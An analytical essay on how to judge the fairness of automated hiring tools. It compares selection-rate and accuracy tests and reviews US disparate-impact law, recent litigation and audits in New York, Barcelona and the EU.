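A shortage of women in the records does not by itself make a model prefer men. If women were a tenth of the applicants and a tenth of the people hired, the word "women's" would not help predict who was hired. The penalty could have arisen because recruiters hired women at a lower rate, or because the models were built to find résumés like those of existing engineers. Goodman, in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, emphasises the second possibility and argues that such a search will almost inevitably reproduce the existing workforce.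 Dastin's report does not specify what the models were trained to predict.

If past discrimination caused a gap in the hiring records, comparing the model with those records would not expose it. Suppose recruiters had hired 10% of men and 5% of equally qualified women. A model that predicts a 10% chance of being hired for these men and 5% for these women matches the records perfectly, so it satisfies equal prediction. A model that predicts 7.5% for everyone would fail, because it overpredicts the women's chances.

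Amazon's project does not test this argument well because the models had other faults. They often recommended unqualified people, and Dastin's sources described the results as almost random.

### What selection rates can catch

Comparing selection rates would expose the model that halves women's chances. The comparison uses only the tool's decisions and the applicants' groups, so biased ratings or hiring records can't distort it. Raghavan and Kim recommend keeping such comparisons in audits for this reason, despite their many criticisms of the four-fifths rule.

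But a tool that assigns scores at random would also pass, and selection rates can't show whether a gap between groups reflects a real difference in performance. The next table compares four situations in the earlier example with supervisors' ratings. Gaps are in standard deviations.

| What is actually happening | Score gap | Rating gap | Regression test | Selection rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups perform equally, sound test, biased ratings | 0 | 0.25 | Finds bias | Equal |
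| Real performance gap, within-group scoring | 0 | 0.25 | Finds bias | Equal |
| Groups perform equally, biased test, biased ratings | 0.5 | 0.25 | Finds no bias | Unequal |
| Real performance gap, sound test | 0.5 | 0.25 | Finds no bias | Unequal |

If the performance gap is real, the ratings are accurate and the regression test correctly shows whether the scores are biased. If the groups actually perform equally, the regression test is wrong and comparing selection rates gives the right answer. An auditor therefore has to make an assumption about whether the groups perform equally before choosing a test.

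### Trusting the measurements or assuming equality

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian set out these assumptions formally in *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (2016). They distinguish the quality a decision-maker cares about from the data used as a proxy for it. For example, an employer might care about knowledge of the job but see only years of experience.

One assumption, which they call "what you see is what you get", is that the data measure that quality accurately. An employer can then treat people fairly by giving similar decisions to applicants with similar records. The alternative, "we're all equal", is that groups are alike in the underlying quality, so any sizeable gap in the data comes from distorted measurement. This supports equal outcomes. (Friedler and colleagues note that someone might also adopt it as a policy, on the view that people should not suffer for disadvantages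 outside their control.)

Both approaches fail if the groups really differ but the data exaggerate the difference. If an employer treats the records as accurate, the lower-scoring group ends up further behind than its abilities justify. If it equalises outcomes, some members of the other group get worse decisions than less able people do.

Accuracy tests are meaningful if we assume that the measurements are accurate, but there are several such tests. Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory*, try to narrow the choice. They object to what they call disparity amplification, where the gap between two groups' selection rates is larger than the gap between the shares of each group who are truly qualified. If the groups are equally qualified, only equal selection rates avoid it.

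If the performance data are accurate, equal error rates are enough to prevent amplification because, by the earlier formula, the gap in selection rates equals the gap in base rates multiplied by h − f, which can't exceed 1. A perfect predictor also meets the requirement of equal error rates.

Predictive parity offers no such protection. Suppose 50% of group A and 30% of group B are qualified, and a tool selects 99% of group A and 1% of group B. If, in each group, 50.2% of the people it selects and 29.8% of the people it rejects are qualified, its decisions are equally reliable for both groups. But it turns a 20-point difference in qualification rates into a 98-point difference in selection rates.

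As Thorndike noticed, equal prediction can also amplify a gap, though less dramatically. Someone who thinks Cleary's definition captures fairness would probably reject Yeom and Tschantz's standard for this reason. Their theorem shows what follows from objecting to amplification, but not that everyone should object to it.

Yeom and Tschantz doubt that either assumption is usually true and suggest estimating what fraction of the measured performance gap is real. Suppose supervisors rate 50% of group A and 40% of group B as successful, and half of that gap is real. The tool's selection rates may then differ by at most 5 percentage points. The limit would be zero if none of the gap were real and 10 points if all of it were. Overestimating the real fraction allows amplification, while underestimating it makes the tool less accurate than it could be.

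This is a more sensible way to frame the disagreement, because most people who have looked at the evidence would put the fraction somewhere between none and all. But nobody can calculate it from the disputed ratings alone.

### Can an employer show that its ratings are biased?

Defenders of accuracy tests can reply that critics should show that the ratings are biased, not assume it. A gap in ratings does not prove prejudice, and a critic who treats every gap as a measurement error makes the claim of bias impossible to refute. Ratings may also be too high for a minority group, as Mracek found, and correcting them would then widen the measured gap.

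This is a fair objection to assuming equality without evidence, but trusting the ratings is also an assumption. An employer that wants to rely on an accuracy test should be able to explain why it trusts the performance measure, and it has several ways to check whether that measure is biased.

The employer can begin by comparing ratings with objective results for the same people, such as calls resolved, customer complaints and length of stay at the call centre. If the two groups resolve equally many calls of similar difficulty, but supervisors rate one group 0.25 standard deviations lower, the employer should suspect the ratings. If the objective gap is also 0.25 standard deviations, the employer should check that both groups had similar shifts, training and customers before concluding that the difference is real.

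Using several measures of job performance helps because they are unlikely to share all the same faults. A test that overpredicts a group's ratings, sales and quality scores by similar amounts is more likely to be at fault than one that overpredicts ratings alone. But if all the measures depend on the same manager's decisions about who gets good assignments, they are not independent checks.

The employer can also have supervisors from different groups rate the same workers. Rotundo and Sackett (1999), in *Effect of rater race on conclusions regarding differential prediction*, studied the effect of the rater's race on findings of predictive bias in cognitive tests. *Differential Prediction* (2008), a thesis on detecting rating bias, argues that the regression method is useful for this only if the analyst accounts for both the rater's race and the worker's. Disagreement between the raters would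 show that someone is biased, but not who. Someone who doesn't know the worker's race could help by judging the work itself, such as a call transcript with names removed.

Raghavan and Kim suggest another warning sign, which is a sharp difference between the models that best predict results for each group. This may mean that similar people are receiving different ratings, but the same pattern can come from the test, as the example at the start of this section showed. Raghavan and Kim acknowledge that technical methods alone can't fully detect this kind of bias, and recommend that firms also document how they defined the result and where the data came from.

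Finally, an employer can hire some applicants regardless of score, for instance by filling one place in twenty by lottery from everyone who meets the basic requirements. This loses about a twentieth of the benefit of using the score, but the employer learns how people it would normally reject perform. It also avoids range restriction among the lottery hires and breaks the cycle in which past recruiters' choices become the next model's training data. Supervisors should not know the scores or who was hired by lottery, because this could affect their ratings.

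A lottery doesn't correct for a supervisor who rates one group too harshly, so the employer still needs a trustworthy measure of performance. It would also need about 250 lottery hires from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a performance gap of 0.25 standard deviations. If it filled one place in twenty by lottery, that would mean about 10,000 hires in total. Detecting a gap of 0.06 standard deviations, the possible exaggeration in Ford and colleagues' data, would take more than 4,000 people from each group if the analyst compared group averages on a single measure. Comparing two measures for the same workers could reduce that number, but few employers could do it without pooling their records.

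## Which of the two do the law and audits check?

American law checks outcomes first. It considers accuracy only if the outcomes are unequal, and even then an employer seldom has to show that its tool is equally accurate for each group. Most audits of hiring software measure only outcomes.

### The three steps of a disparate-impact case

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits disparate treatment in employment, which means treating people differently because of their race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Since 1971 courts have read it to prohibit disparate impact too, which means using a neutral-looking rule or test that disproportionately screens out one group without a good enough business reason. Someone who alleges disparate impact does not have to prove that the employer meant to discriminate.

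Congress wrote the steps of such a case into the statute in 1991. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion by Justice Department lawyers who want to narrow these claims, lists them:

1. The applicant must show that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer can answer by showing that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
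3. The applicant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

Suppose rejected applicants sue a call centre that interviewed 50% of its white applicants and 30% of its Black applicants. They open their case with those figures. The call centre replies with a study in which its scores have a correlation of 0.3 with how long employees stay. The applicants then need to point to another tool that predicts retention equally well and rejects fewer Black applicants. HireVue's lightly penalised model suggests that such tools can exist, but the call centre's lawyer could argue that the model is less effective because its validity is slightly lower, or that it costs more.

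The employer's answer at step two is about whether the test is accurate, not whether it is equally accurate for each group. A validity study usually gives one figure for everyone. Suppose 80% of a firm's workers are white and 20% are Black, and both groups have the same average test scores and performance ratings. If the test has a validity of 0.4 for the white workers and zero for the Black workers, its overall validity is 0.32. That is slightly better than the revised average for cognitive tests, so the employer would have a respectable defence even though the test does not predict how well its Black applicants would perform.

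### From *Griggs* to *Ricci*

*Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the case that established disparate impact, concerned a power company that required a high school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Neither requirement was significantly related to job performance, and both disproportionately excluded Black applicants and employees. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, although the company's jobs were segregated by race and it introduced a test requirement on the day Title VII took effect. The Supreme Court still ruled against the company, holding that the law covers practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation" and that an employer can defend such practices by showing that they are related to job performance.

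The Court objected to unequal outcomes because the requirements that produced them predicted little or nothing. It did not demand equal outcomes, and it could have upheld a test with the same effect if good evidence had supported it.

The Uniform Guidelines of 1978 turned this into a procedure, under which a selection tool with adverse impact is discriminatory unless the employer has validated it. The employer can validate it by showing statistically that scores predict performance, by showing that the test is a representative sample of the job (such as a typing test for a typist), or by showing that it measures a characteristic that matters for the job. Only the statistical method requires performance data. The guidelines also direct an employer whose test has adverse impact to investigate whether the gap in scores matches a gap in performance, but only where this is technically feasible.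 Most employers' samples are too small for that investigation.

A tool without adverse impact needs no validity study. This saves investigators' time, but it leaves equal selection rates as the only check on a tool that passes. A lottery would satisfy the guidelines, and so would the earlier tool that chose at random among Black applicants but not among others.

It also gives employers a reason to care more about the numbers than the test. The Supreme Court raised this concern in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), where most of an Alaskan salmon company's cannery workers were nonwhite and most workers in its other jobs were white. The Court held that this contrast did not establish a claim and that workers must identify the specific practice that caused the disparity. Otherwise, it reasoned, many employers would have little choice but to adopt racial quotas. The Court also put the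 burden of persuasion on workers over whether the practice was justified. Congress returned that burden to employers in 1991 but kept the requirement to identify a specific practice.

*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) involved an employer that did act on unequal results. White firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, did better than the others on a promotion exam, and the city threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact suit. The Supreme Court ruled that this was itself racial discrimination, because the city lacked a "strong basis in evidence" for thinking it would have lost such a suit. The city would have needed evidence that the exam was not job-related, or that the city had turned down an equally valid alternative with less disparate impact.

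An employer therefore needs evidence about accuracy to keep a test with unequal results, and also to discard one. The Court did leave room for an employer to consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity. Nobody has settled whether training a model under a constraint on its selection rates falls within that freedom. (The 1991 ban on adjusting scores by race or sex applies separately.)

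### The opinion of 9 June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14281 on 23 April 2025. It directed the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact theory in civil rights enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. The EEOC has also deleted its guidance on assessing adverse impact in AI hiring tools.

In February 2026 the EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, asked the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, whether the disparate-impact provisions were constitutional as the agency interpreted them. The office answered on 9 June that they were not. It argued that the Constitution forbids the government to discriminate by race or to push others into doing so. It also argued that nearly every job requirement affects some group more than another, so employers who can lose a lawsuit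 over unequal outcomes will hire by race to equalize them. The office therefore reads disparate impact as a way of exposing hidden intent, with employers liable only when the circumstances suggest deliberate discrimination.

That reading makes every step harder for applicants. From the first complaint onwards, they must show that the practice itself caused the gap, rather than an outside factor or another of the employer's practices. They must also prove that their alternative is equally effective, and they lose if its cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable.

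The biggest change is at step two, where the Office of Legal Counsel presumes that aptitude tests, SAT scores, background checks and high school graduation requirements are job-related. Under this approach, only a practice with no plausible connection to the job could make an employer liable. As the Justice Department summarised it, an employer only has to show that a practice is reasonable, is useful or helps serve a valid business purpose.

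The list of presumptively job-related requirements includes both kinds that the Supreme Court struck down in *Griggs*. The office attributes that decision to a serious risk that Duke Power had discriminated on purpose, but the Court relied on the lack of any significant relation to job performance. The presumption also means that nobody has to check whether a test predicts performance in a particular workplace. In some of the GATB studies, scores barely predicted Black workers' ratings, yet an employer in one of those workplaces could defend the test because tests of that kind are usually related to work.

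The office's argument about incentives is stronger. In a footnote it observes that employers often can't tell whether a tool has adverse impact until they have counted the results by race. Under the guidelines, employers don't need a validity study if the results are even across races, which rewards them for evening out the results by any means. But this incentive exists because the guidelines require evidence only when outcomes are unequal. Requiring every employer to provide some evidence that its tool works, whatever its selection rates, would remove the incentive and keep the check on accuracy.

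Federal agencies already operate under a similar rule. In July 2026 the government's personnel office, OPM, removed references to the guidelines from its hiring regulations but kept the requirements that selection methods be job-related, professionally developed and based on a sound analysis of the job.

The office also rightly complains about paperwork. The guidelines list 34 essential items of documentation for a statistical validity study, 19 for a study based on the test's content and 25 for one based on the characteristic it measures. Few small employers could document any of these studies without a consultant.

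### The critics' replies

Before the opinion appeared, the testing profession opposed withdrawing the guidelines. SIOP's *The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2025) argues that they are a framework for hiring on merit, and that without them "merit" could mean whatever a manager thinks it means. SIOP would accept a modernised replacement, but not repeal without one.

The brief overstates its economic case when it says that validated tools can raise productivity by 20–50%. It cites Sackett and colleagues' 2022 paper, which lowered the standard estimates of validity. By the formula the National Academies committee examined, a structured interview with the revised validity of 0.42 would produce a gain worth about 30% of wages under Hunter's generous assumptions and 12% under the committee's more cautious ones. Even under Hunter's assumptions, a 50% gain would require a validity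 of 0.71, well above the 0.61 that Sackett and colleagues found for six tools combined.

On 1 July a group of former EEOC leaders, including the former chairs Charlotte Burrows and Jenny Yang, published a legal rebuttal. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026), an alert from a law firm that advises employers, summarises their arguments:

- Title VII has never been limited to intentional discrimination. Since 1964 it has also covered practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of job opportunities.
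- The Justice Department relies heavily on a concurrence in *Ricci* that Justice Scalia wrote alone, and passes over the way the majority reconciled the two kinds of claim.
- Presuming that tests are job-related contradicts the statute and would encourage employers to use criteria they have never checked.
- The department offers no evidence that the law pressures employers into race-based decisions.
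- Disparate impact is one of the few legal checks on automated hiring systems, and the opinion would let employers use AI tools without validating them.

The critics have the stronger argument about the statute. Congress required employers to "demonstrate" that a practice is job-related, and did so to overrule a decision that had put the burden of proof on workers. Presuming job-relatedness returns much of that burden to workers. The critics' complaint about missing evidence is less convincing, because institutions do sometimes equalise results by race. The Employment Service did so through within-group scoring, and New Haven did something similar when it cancelled an exam for fear of a lawsuit.

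The constitutional question is still open, and the Supreme Court expressly declined to answer it in *Ricci*. In *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), the Court narrowed the Voting Rights Act to results that strongly suggest intentional discrimination, and the Office of Legal Counsel wants Title VII narrowed in the same way. The former officials reply that *Callais* concerned the deliberate use of race in drawing electoral districts, which has little to do with hiring tests.

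### Where the guidelines stand

In July, the EEOC listed plans to split the repeal into two parts, according to Seyfarth's *EEOC Identifies Broad Rulemaking Initiative* (2026), an update from another employers' law firm. One would withdraw the guidelines' interpretation of the law, and the agency listed it as ready for a final rule although it had not published a proposed one. The other would end the duty to keep records of how selection tools affect different groups. In October, Law360 reported that the proposed rescission was under review at the White House. The existing rules remain in force until the EEOC completes the process. NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations* advises private employers that they do not yet need to change how they validate their tools, but should prepare for the repeal.

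The agency is also withdrawing related rules. In October it voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on screening applicants by criminal record (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). In July it voted 2–1 to propose ending the annual reports in which larger employers count their workers by race, sex and type of job. Employers have filed these reports since 1966, and the agency now considers the data unnecessary and the burden substantial (Greene, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*).

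The recordkeeping rules could matter more for hiring tools than the guidelines' legal interpretation. Seyfarth points out that these rules and the annual reports have given employers the legal basis for asking applicants their race and sex. Without that information, an employer can't compare selection rates or accuracy between groups, unless it guesses applicants' race as HireVue's researchers did.

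DirectEmployers (2026), an employers' association, gives the EEOC's latest estimate of the cost of keeping records under the guidelines. It comes to 15.4 million hours a year for 887,869 employers and about 1.85 billion applications. That works out at 17 hours per employer, or 30 seconds per application, which seems a modest price for the only data that can support either kind of check. (Validation studies cost far more, but employers need those only if they find adverse impact.)

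### What still binds employers

An Office of Legal Counsel opinion does not amend the statute or bind the courts. As Husch Blackwell notes, applicants can still sue under Title VII regardless of what the federal government chooses to enforce, and states and cities can enforce their own laws, some of which go further.

The most closely watched private suit is *Mobley v. Workday*. Workday sells recruiting software to other companies. Derek Mobley sued in February 2023. Since 2017, he had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use the software, without success. According to HR Dive, many rejections arrived immediately or in the middle of the night, so Mobley inferred that software had made the decision. The suit alleges discrimination by race, age and disability. Workday calls the claims false. It says its tools evaluate only job qualifications and its customers control their own hiring.

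In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which applicants aged 40 or over can choose to join. Workday objected that the group might include hundreds of millions of people. Lin replied that if the plaintiffs have alleged widespread discrimination, that is no reason to keep people from hearing about the case. Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit* reports that AARP, which campaigns for older Americans, has since filed arguments defending the disparate-impact theory.

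By June 2026 the plaintiffs were on their third amended complaint. Lin issued a ruling on 22 June, 13 days after the Justice Department's opinion, which Maatman, Brown and Underwood describe in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. Lin allowed claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act, even for applicants who live outside the state, because the plaintiffs say that Workday designs and runs its screening tools from its California headquarters. Under California law, Workday can be directly liable for its own part in screening, even if the employers that use its software are not.

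Lin also let one plaintiff, a cancer survivor with asthma, pursue a disability claim. The plaintiff alleges that software can infer poor health from signs such as medical leave and screen people out on that basis. Lin dismissed a new claim of discrimination against Asian Americans and a theory about how Workday hires its own staff, because the plaintiffs had not obtained permission to add either one.

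These rulings cover who may sue and over what. They do not establish whether Workday's software selects groups at different rates, let alone whether its scores predict performance. If the case reaches those questions, the plaintiffs will have to start with selection rates. The federal opinion may not help Workday much, since the Office of Legal Counsel expressly did not address age claims, and California's statute does not depend on the office's reading of Title VII.

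### New York's audits

New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, requires an annual independent audit of automated tools that employers use to make or substantially assist hiring decisions, even if no one has sued. The auditor calculates an adverse-impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two, and the employer publishes a summary. The law does not require the auditor to test whether the scores predict job performance, either within each group or overall. It also sets no minimum ratio, so employers can keep using a tool with low ratios.

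For tools that produce scores, the auditor compares the share of each group scoring above the median. As in Eightfold's study, this understates the disparity when employers pick only a few of the top scorers. If two equally large groups have average scores 0.2 standard deviations apart, the ratio of the lower-scoring group's share to the higher-scoring group's is 0.85 at the median but 0.69 at a cutoff that only the top 10% of the higher-scoring group reach.

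*Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) cites 2024 research that found published audits for only 5% of the employers the law covers. Of those audits, 96% reported passing ratios. The high pass rate is weak evidence that the tools treat groups similarly, because an employer with a bad result has good reason not to publish it.

### An employment agency in Barcelona

A fuller audit of outcomes can find what a single ratio misses. Galdón-Clavell, of the auditing company Eticas.ai, examined Barcelona Activa, the city's employment agency. An analyst there turns each vacancy into filters and keywords, searches a commercial platform called TalentClue, reviews the resulting profiles and sends the employer a shortlist. The audit covered about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy between September 2017 and September 2022.

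Overall, results for men and women were statistically indistinguishable. For jobs with mid-range salaries, however, women reached the shortlist at 0.786 times the rate of men, just under four-fifths. For women aged 46 to 55, the ratio was 0.77. Non-binary candidates reached the shortlist at less than a third of the rate of men, but the data included only 285 such entries.

Equal totals can hide such a gap. Suppose the agency considers 1,000 men and 1,000 women for mid-salary jobs and shortlists 30% of the men and 23.6% of the women. It considers the same numbers for other jobs and shortlists 20% of the men and 26.4% of the women. The ratio of women's shortlisting rate to men's is 0.79 for mid-salary jobs, but the agency has shortlisted 25% of each sex overall.

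An auditor who divides the data by salary, age, sector, education and contract type will find some low ratios by chance. The mid-salary result had a probability below 0.001 of arising that way, but it is so close to 0.8 that whether it falls above or below matters little. The overall gap between the sexes in shortlisting also shrank from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, so audits in different years could have given quite different impressions.

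The audit also found that the data included nobody aged 55 or over, although this age group makes up 15.6% of the city's labour force. A group with no candidates has no selection rate, so Galdón-Clavell found the gap only by comparing the agency's candidates with official labour statistics.

The audit could not measure accuracy because the data contained nothing on candidates' skills, qualifications or work experience, and Barcelona Activa does not systematically record what happens after it sends a shortlist. Nobody can therefore tell whether the women it passed over would have done the jobs better or worse than the men it chose. It is also unclear how much of the gap came from the software. The agency does not know how TalentClue matches and ranks people, it keeps no record of which profiles a search left out, and its analysts do not document their keywords or their reasons for choosing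 candidates.

### Changing only the name

Another kind of audit changes only the name, or some other sign of identity, on a résumé and checks whether the result changes. It measures neither group outcomes nor accuracy. The method comes from experiments with human recruiters. In the best-known one, from 2004, researchers answered job advertisements with invented résumés, and those with distinctively white-sounding names received substantially more replies than the same résumés with Black-sounding names. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) summarises two 2024 studies that applied the idea to language models. One found many of the gender and racial disparities familiar from older hiring software. The other found that changing names in otherwise identical prompts shifted the models' hiring decisions.

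Software makes it practical to repeat these tests every time a vendor retrains its model. Yashwant and colleagues, most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, used language models to write résumés for 100 invented candidates, some suited to the job and some not. They then made nine altered versions with details suggesting a candidate's sex, age, place of residence, language or disability, but not race. A matching model ranked the candidates for five jobs, and the researchers applied nine measures to the neutral version and each altered one, for a total of 90 checks.

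The added details did not move scores, or push people off the shortlist, by more than the researchers' tolerances. Results were borderline for how far candidates moved in the ranking and for how well the ranking placed suitable candidates near the top. One of the borderline results was for the neutral résumés, which had no added personal details, so it looks like a weakness in the ranking rather than bias. The study mainly demonstrates the method on a small invented sample, and it doesn't establish that ManpowerGroup's tools or anyone else's are fair.

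A tool can pass a name-swap test and still have a large adverse impact. For example, a cognitive test marked by a machine that isn't given the candidate's name passes, despite the wide gap between Black and white candidates' scores. The table compares four tools, assuming many applicants.

| Tool | Equal selection rates? | Same score if only identity changes? | Predicts performance? |
|---|---|---|---|
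| Lottery | Yes | Yes, on average | No |
| Cognitive test marked without names | No | Yes | Moderately |
| The same test with within-group scoring | Yes | No | Moderately |
| Model that works for white applicants but is noise for Black applicants | Yes | Yes, if it ignores identity | Only for white applicants |

A name-swap test checks for what the law calls disparate treatment. It is the audit closest to current federal priorities because, according to Seyfarth, the EEOC intends to concentrate on disparate treatment and rely on disparate impact as little as possible. But the test detects bias only in response to the details the auditor changes. Swapping "James" for "Emily" on a résumé would not have revealed how Amazon's models treated graduates of women's colleges.

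### The European Union's duties

The EU's AI Act classifies software that evaluates job candidates as high-risk. Developers must manage risks, make human oversight possible and monitor their systems after sale. They must also examine their data for possible biases, achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and state it in the instructions. Where appropriate, the instructions must describe how the system performs for specific groups of people. This last requirement is closer to requiring equal accuracy than anything in Local Law 144.

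None of these duties depends on a finding of adverse impact, so in principle a lottery would not comply. However, the Act sets no minimum accuracy and no maximum difference between groups. It also can't guarantee that developers measure the right thing. For example, a vendor could report excellent accuracy at predicting whom recruiters chose in the past.

EU law separately prohibits indirect discrimination, which resembles disparate impact. Galdón-Clavell explains that EU law has no numerical threshold like the four-fifths rule. The Act's high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but changes agreed in May 2026 give developers and employers until 2 December 2027 to comply.

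### Auditing both before deployment

Raghavan and Kim propose that developers check both outcomes and accuracy before anyone uses a tool. At that stage the developer can still change the model without taking a job offer away from anybody.

For the call centre, the developer would keep some past employees' records out of the training data. It would score these people, find each group's selection rate at the cutoff the firm plans to use, and compare predictions with actual retention in each group. If the model's predictions were no better than chance for Black applicants, the accuracy comparison would show it even if selection rates were equal. A model that had accurately learned a biased supervisor's ratings would pass the accuracy comparison, but its selection rates would draw attention to the problem.

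Such an audit would still cover only people whom some employer had hired, and the firm's applicants might differ from them. The firm would have to repeat the selection-rate check on its own applicants, and the accuracy check once the new employees had been there long enough. Barcelona's figures changed over five years, which is a good reason to do this more than once.

The same work would prepare an employer for all three steps of a lawsuit. The employer would know its selection rates, have a validity study and, if the developer had compared several models, know whether an equally accurate one had less impact. But acting on the results carries a legal risk. The Office of Legal Counsel regards even a race-neutral change as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. On that view, a developer that drops a model because it selects too few Black applicants is exposed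 to a claim from the white applicants the model would have selected. Dropping a model because it predicts badly for Black applicants is probably safer, because the reason is accuracy. The developer needs to know the race of the people in its records to find out which problem it has, and fewer employers will collect that information if the EEOC ends its recordkeeping rules.

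## Which demand has the better moral claim?

The law limits what an employer may do about unequal scores, but it doesn't settle whether a rejected applicant is right to call a tool unfair. In 1976 the psychologists John Hunter and Frank Schmidt, who later made the case for using the GATB in every occupation, argued that statistics couldn't settle it either. They traced the competing definitions of fairness to three ethical positions that contradict one another, and admitted that they couldn't agree on a definition themselves. Hutchinson and Mitchell credit them with bringing ethical theory into the debate over test fairness.

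### Three ethical positions

Under unqualified individualism, an employer should hire the people with the highest forecasts and use any information that improves those forecasts, including race and sex. Under qualified individualism, the employer should also hire the people with the highest forecasts, but must not use race or sex even when they would improve the forecasts. Supporters of quotas hold that each group should receive a set share of the jobs, usually its share of the population or of the applicants.

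The two kinds of individualism agree only if one prediction line fits every group. Suppose average ratings follow the line 20 + 0.5S for the majority and 25 + 0.5S for the minority, where S is the applicant's score. A minority applicant who scores 55 has a forecast rating of 52.5, and a majority applicant who scores 60 has a forecast rating of 50. An unqualified individualist hires the minority applicant because that forecast is higher, while a qualified individualist ignores race and hires the majority applicant, who has the higher score.

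Unqualified individualism looks much less attractive when a test instead overpredicts a disadvantaged group's performance. By the earlier rough calculation for cognitive tests, Black workers' ratings average 0.16 standard deviations below those of white workers with the same score. A Black applicant would then have to score about half a standard deviation higher than a white applicant to get the same forecast. That would penalise able people for a group average, which may itself reflect biased ratings.

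Equal prediction fits unqualified individualism best, because an employer can always achieve it by fitting a separate prediction line for each group. A qualified individualist gets equal prediction only if the test predicts equally well for each group without adjustment. Equal outcomes is a quota in which each group's share of the places matches its share of the applicants. Thorndike's and Cole's rules also divide the places among groups, but according to how many people in each group would succeed.

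### The case for equal prediction

Under Guion's 1966 definition, people who are equally likely to succeed in a job should be equally likely to get it. An employer that follows this principle can give rejected applicants a job-related reason. The principle also protects customers and colleagues, who bear some of the harm from a bad hire.

A lottery would satisfy Guion's principle, because it gives everyone the same chance, including people with equal prospects. The principle therefore supports hiring the applicants with the highest forecasts only if we add the premise that better prospects give someone a better claim to the job.

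Most people accept something like that premise and call it merit. Susan Sturm and Lani Guinier, writing in Boston Review, agree that someone merits a job by having the qualities needed to do it well, but object when critics of affirmative action equate those qualities with rank on a paper test. The figures support their objection. If two applicants score one standard deviation apart on a test with a validity of 0.31, the higher scorer will turn out to be the better worker about 59% of the time. That is a reason to prefer the higher scorer, but it hardly proves that this person deserves the job.

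The philosopher Hedden (2021) makes a more general argument for the same side in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*. Hedden considers eleven criteria that compare predictions with results, and argues that only calibration within groups could be necessary for a prediction to be fair. Under this criterion, a score of 70% means a 70% chance of success whatever the person's group. To test the criteria, Hedden describes an obviously fair prediction and checks which of them it violates.

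Imagine 40 people who each receive, at random, a weighted coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads. The people then go at random into two rooms of 20. Someone reads the labels and predicts heads whenever the chance is above 50%. Nobody could predict better, and the predictions don't depend on the rooms.

In room A, 12 people have coins with a 75% chance of heads and 8 have coins with a 12.5% chance. In room B, 10 people have 60% coins and 10 have 40% coins. Suppose each kind of coin lands heads exactly as often as its label implies. Room A gets 9 heads from the first kind and 1 from the second, and room B gets 6 and 4. Both rooms therefore have 10 heads among 20 people, so the base rates are equal. These are the results for the other ten criteria:

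| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of people who get heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people who get tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| Share of tails people wrongly predicted to get heads | 30% | 40% |
| Share of heads people wrongly predicted to get tails | 10% | 40% |
| Share of heads predictions that are right | 75% | 60% |
| Share of tails predictions that are right | 87.5% | 60% |
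| First error rate divided by the second | 3 | 1 |
| Share of all predictions that are wrong | 20% | 40% |
| Share of people predicted to get heads | 60% | 50% |
| Predicted heads for each actual heads | 1.2 | 1.0 |

The two rooms differ in every row of the table. If heads meant success in a job, an employer using these predictions would reject four of the ten capable people in room B and only one of the ten in room A. Yet nobody in room B got a worse prediction than someone in room A with the same coin. The error rates differ because room A contains mostly clear cases and room B only borderline ones. Only calibration holds, since a 60% coin lands heads 60% of the time in either room.

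Hedden defends calibration by arguing that without it, the same score would be evidence of different things depending on a person's group. If the coins had no labels, but we knew that everyone in room A had a 10% coin and everyone in room B a 30% coin, the only way to calibrate the scores would be to use the room. In that case, Hedden would rather drop the rule against using group membership than drop calibration, as would an unqualified individualist.

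Calibration is not enough for fairness, and Hedden accepts that it probably isn't. Suppose the predictor reads the labels in room A but not in room B, and gives everyone in room B a score of 50%. Ten of the 20 people in room B get heads, so the scores are still calibrated. An employer that hires everyone with a score above 50% will take 12 people from room A and nobody from room B.

### People and coins

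*People are not coins* (Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues, 2022) objects that the coin example doesn't settle what fairness requires of predictions about people. A coin's label describes that coin, and someone could check it by throwing the coin a thousand times. An employer can't hire the same applicant a thousand times, so it forecasts the applicant's performance from records of other people. The example shows that a prediction can be fair without equal error rates. But equal error rates could still be necessary for fairness when a prediction about one person relies on data about others, as nearly all the predictions that matter do.

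Viganò and colleagues think the difference matters morally. They compare two ways for an insurer to price a driver's policy, one using only that driver's past accidents and the other using the accidents of people of the same age and sex. Many people feel the second is unfair, because the driver pays for what others did. Some philosophers explain this feeling by appealing to a duty to treat people as individuals. That duty can give way when individual information is too expensive or when a great deal is at stake, as when a doctor in an emergency uses group statistics to choose a treatment.

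Viganò and colleagues take from the legal scholar Frederick Schauer the objection that individual evidence also relies on generalisations. They answer that generalising from one person's past to the same person's future differs from generalising across people. Another objection is that if forecasts from other people's data are already unfair, no statistical criterion can make them fair. They answer that such a forecast may be justified overall, but perhaps only if its mistakes harm the groups proportionately, which equal error rates might achieve.

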